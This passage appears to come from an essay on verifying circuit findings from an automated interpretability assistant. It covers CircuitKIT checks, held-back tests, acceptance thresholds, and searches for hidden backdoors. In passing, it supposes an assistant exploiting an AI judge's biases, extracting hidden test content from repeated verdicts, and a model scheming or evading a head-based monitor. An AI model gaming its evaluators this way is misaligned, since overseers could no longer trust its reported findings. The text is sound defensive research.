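A robustness result can also be weaker than it looks. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its patching score changed by 0.00 when they paraphrased the prompts. The score would also have stayed the same if the paraphrasing tool had left the prompts unchanged, and Seth and colleagues warn that their tools may find nothing to change in safety-related prompts. The same circuit recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse under patching but scored −2.61 under zero ablation. Software that cut off scores at zero would have hidden this reversal, in which the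 circuit leaned more towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones.

Five of the six checks run the circuit with the rest of the model replaced, so they mainly test whether the listed parts suffice. Robustness and generalisation also give evidence about other inputs. Stability gives only weak evidence of uniqueness, because repeating one search method won't reveal a circuit that only another method would find. No check removes the circuit from the full model, looks for surplus parts, tests completeness by removing the same parts from both circuit and model, or uses the written explanation. A finding can therefore pass all six checks even if most of its claims are untested.

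### Rival ideas of what to test

Some advocates of automating safety research think interpretability suits automation unusually well because software can verify progress. They would grade the methods an assistant develops instead of its explanations. The assistant would design a method for reading a model's internals while working on one set of tasks. A separate agent would then apply the method to tasks the assistant never saw, such as predicting which training example would improve the model most. The right answers to these tasks can be found by brute force. The assistant would be rewarded if its method gave better predictions, or needed less computation, than studying the model's behaviour alone.

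This approach keeps the test away from the assistant and doesn't require anyone to define a good circuit. But it works only where software can check the answers. If an AI judge supplied them, the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's biases. Even the approach's advocates doubt that methods developed this way would reveal whether a model is scheming towards a distant goal. The winning method might also be a collection of narrow predictors that explains nothing. Even a method that does well on average can be wrong about the circuit under review, so this evidence belongs in the starting figure.

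Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts find and fix errors. In one example, a doctor asks which factors a medical model considered before giving advice about surgery, learns that hair colour was one of them, and has its influence removed. The main measure would be the share of planted errors that experts catch with an explanation, compared with no explanation or with the model's own account of its reasoning. Barez would also count how often experts wrongly flag correct answers, and warns that experts may say they are satisfied with explanations that did not help them. This is a research agenda, so there are no results yet.

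The proposal tests the written explanation, which the circuit scores do not measure. But Barez goes too far in claiming that an edit that fixes the problem shows the localisation was correct. A successful edit supports a localisation only if the same edit works less well elsewhere in the model. Seth and colleagues retrained only the 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that a search method ranked as most important for answering yes-or-no questions. With the best of the rankings they report, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7%, but retraining a random 30% raised it to 66.7%. Averaged over 16 combinations of ranking and model, choosing what to retrain by circuit was no better than choosing at random.

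Barez's example also includes a check that adds almost no evidence. The system edits the medical model until an "investigator", a second model trained to read activations, reports that hair colour has no influence. It then checks the correction by querying the investigator again, but the edit was already optimised to produce that answer. The behavioural tests that Barez proposes separately would be much better evidence.

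Sceptics doubt that researchers know what to optimise. "Are We Recovering Mechanisms?" calls for rethinking how people evaluate circuits, since a better search doesn't help if the score ranks the worse candidate higher. Barez likewise says that interpretability has no systematic ground truth. This objection is strong against the claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism, because there is no agreed test for that, but it is weaker against narrow claims. For example, researchers can test whether certain edges reproduce the model's answers on stated prompts under resampling without first agreeing on what a mechanism is. This is a good reason to accept or reject claims one at a time.

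### A procedure for accepting findings

The checks can be arranged in five steps:

1. Before the search, the assistant registers its set-up and the kinds of sentences it means to cover. With its result, it submits a separate list of claims.
2. The assistant runs the open checks, which it may optimise freely. These include faithfulness under resampling, circuit size, a comparison with random circuits, and controls with an empty and a complete graph. A poor result is grounds for rejection, but a good one earns little extra confidence because the search selected for it.
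3. An auditor, preferably built on a different model, rebuilds the measurement from the written description and searches the logs for unreported runs.
4. Someone else runs the held-back checks, which the assistant cannot see. These use new sentence templates, removals of subsets, and interventions whose results the explanation should predict.
5. A person decides on each claim and records what the finding may be used for.

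Whoever keeps the held-back checks should not benefit when a finding is accepted, so it should not be the team that built the assistant. The held-back checks should also use different methods from the open ones. If a circuit works only under zero ablation, it will pass a held-back check that also uses zero ablation, no matter how many new prompts are tested.

The assistant learns a little about the hidden test from every verdict. Suppose a wrong circuit has a 1% chance of passing because the hidden prompts happen to suit it. If the assistant learns only whether each circuit passed, and stops at the first pass, ten submissions raise the chance of a false acceptance to at most 10%. If it continues after a pass and combines all the verdicts, ten verdicts can lead it to any of 1,024 final circuits, and the 1% figure no longer limits the chance of a false acceptance. The assistant learns even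 more from a numerical score, because it can see whether a small change helped. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten.

The holder should therefore count submissions across all of an assistant's findings and retire a test once the assistant has been told the result. If the holder has 30 hidden templates and uses three per report, they can judge ten reports before writing more. They can add retired templates to the open checks.

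What happens after a failure should depend on the kind of failure. Barez makes the same point about edits. If the unwanted behaviour persists, the search probably missed some components, whereas unexpected side effects suggest that someone misunderstood what a component does. For circuit claims, the responses could be:

| Failed check | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt measurement, or the empty-graph control | A bug or an undisclosed choice | Return the report and audit the assistant's other recent findings |
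| New prompts from a known template | The search fitted its own prompts | Reject the circuit |
| New template | The claim is too broad | Narrow the claim, then test it on further hidden templates |
| Removal of a subset | Parts are missing | Withdraw the completeness claim and allow one new search |
| Predicted interventions | The description is wrong | Reject the explanation but keep the list of edges |

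Explaining why a circuit failed a test helps the assistant repair it, but it also reveals more about the test than a bare verdict would, which is another reason to retire used tests. A test can also give an invalid result, which is neither a pass nor a failure and should earn no credit. CircuitKIT, for example, marks a score as invalid when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ.

The procedure also needs testing. Barez suggests deliberately introducing side effects to see whether verification catches them, and measuring how often it wrongly flags a successful edit. Similarly, the holder can slip reports with known faults into the queue. If 10 of 50 faulty reports pass a check, the best estimate of its false-acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. Depending on where the true rate falls in that interval, a single pass would raise confidence from 30%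 to between 53% and 79%.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose an assistant studies IOI in a new model with no published circuit. The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant reports 18 heads, of which four detect the repeated name, six suppress it and eight copy the other name. It claims that these heads are enough to perform the task, that no other part of the model contributes, that each head does the job described, and that the account covers every sentence with two people and one repeated name.

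The circuit does well on the open checks, with a faithfulness of 0.93. The empty graph scores 0 and the complete graph scores 1, so the ablation code works. An auditor built on another company's model gets 0.91 working from the written description. Scores on five fresh samples of prompts range from 0.89 to 0.94, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.91 is unremarkable. The report lists all eleven set-ups found in the logs.

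The holder then tries three hidden templates. On two, the circuit gives the model's answer at least 94% of the time. The third mentions the right name twice. On that template, the model picks the wrong name in 24% of sentences, but the circuit does so in only 3%. The assistant narrows its claim to sentences that mention the right name once, and the circuit passes on two more hidden templates of that kind.

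The reviewer can estimate how likely it is that the heads suffice for these sentences. Suppose the template test passes 90% of right findings and 20% of wrong ones. Passing it then raises the probability that a finding is right from the usual 30% to 66%. The auditor's rebuilt measurement catches some other faults, but it would still pass half of the wrong findings that passed the template test, along with 95% of the right ones. Passing both checks therefore raises the probability to 79%, compared with 90% if the checks were independent.

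To test completeness, the holder removes all eight copying heads from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit's preference for the right name falls from 3.7 to 0.1, but the full model's falls only from 4.0 to 3.3, so something outside the circuit compensates for the missing heads. After one new search, the assistant adds five backup heads, and the larger circuit passes the template test again on fresh sentences. The holder then uses a greedy search to find other subsets of heads to remove. The worst subset leaves a gap of 0.9 between the circuit and the model, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 the holder had set beforehand, so the completeness claim stays withdrawn.

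Finally, a reader who has the written explanation but no access to the model predicts the results of 20 interventions and gets 17 right. Another reader, without the explanation, gets 11 right. The first reader's three errors all concern the same two suppressing heads, so the reviewer rejects the descriptions of those two and provisionally accepts the rest. The reviewer records the finding as a set of 23 heads that suffice for one kind of sentence, without claiming that the set is complete or unique.

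### How strict to be for each use

Whether 79% is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting on a correct finding gains B and acting on a wrong one loses L, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the finding is correct is above L/(B + L).

A finding used only as a lead for human study can be accepted even if it is unlikely to be right. If a right lead saves a researcher 20 hours and a wrong one wastes two, the threshold is a 2/22, or 9%, chance of being right. Even an untested finding from this assistant would exceed that, so the open checks are useful mainly for deciding which leads to study first.

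Editing a model in use is riskier. If a bad edit does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold for accepting a finding is 90%, which the invented finding doesn't reach. Even when faithfulness scores are high, the edit still needs testing. When Seth and colleagues pruned 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's heads and MLP layers, the ranking from IBCircuit preserved 98.6% of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The ranking from EAP-IG preserved only 57.1%, little more than the 51.9% from random pruning. Across ten rankings, higher patching scores were associated with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78), though this result is for one model and one task, and the sign of the relationship changes on others. When Seth and colleagues instead reduced the precision of some components, accuracy was correlated with the ablation score (0.73) but not clearly with the patching score.

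Anyone who edits a model should therefore test the target behaviour and unrelated abilities, and check whether the behaviour returns in another form. In monitoring, an alarm based on one set of heads will miss the behaviour when the model produces it by another route. Backup components matter more for editing and monitoring than for a finding used only as a lead for further investigation.

If a finding serves as evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, a mistake could do far more harm. If the loss from accepting a false finding is 999 times the gain from accepting a true one, the threshold for acceptance is 99.9%. Reaching it from 30% would take six passes on independent checks of the quality assumed above. CircuitKIT has six checks, but five of them rely on the same kind of run.

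### Claims that a mechanism is absent

One good example can establish that a mechanism exists, but showing that it doesn't exist requires accounting for every part of the model and every input that might activate it. A faithful but incomplete circuit can still be useful as a lead, but when it is used to claim that a mechanism is absent, the part it leaves out may be the dangerous one.

Faithfulness does not help here, because the formula for F divides by the difference between the model's behaviour on clean and corrupted prompts. If the model never shows the dangerous behaviour during testing, that difference is close to zero and the score is invalid. Tracing influence on ordinary prompts does not help either, because a dormant mechanism has no influence to trace.

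Limiting where the mechanism could be would make the task smaller. *How interpretability can be impactful* suggests that if networks turn out to be highly modular, researchers might be able to argue that deception could arise only in one sub-module, and would then have to locate and fully understand only that module. They would still need a complete account of the module and a complete argument that nothing outside it could do the same job. Even then, a model that is not deceptive now, perhaps because of a mistake in its reasoning, could become deceptive when it sees new data.

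The alternative is to search for the mechanism and calculate how much an empty result lowers the probability that it exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a hidden backdoor, and a search would find it 80% of the time. After one search that finds nothing, the chance is still about 2%. Getting it below 0.1% takes three independent searches that all find nothing. Repeating a search that would miss the same backdoors does not lower the chance any further.

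The 80% detection rate has to be measured on models with planted backdoors, which Barez proposes to use without telling the system what to look for. But people can plant only the kinds of mechanism they have thought of. If a search finds only 30% of real backdoors, one empty result leaves a 7% chance that the model has one, and getting below 0.1% takes 14 independent searches that all find nothing. A claim of absence should therefore state which kinds of mechanism the search covered and how often it found planted examples of each. The claim should lapse if the model is trained further.
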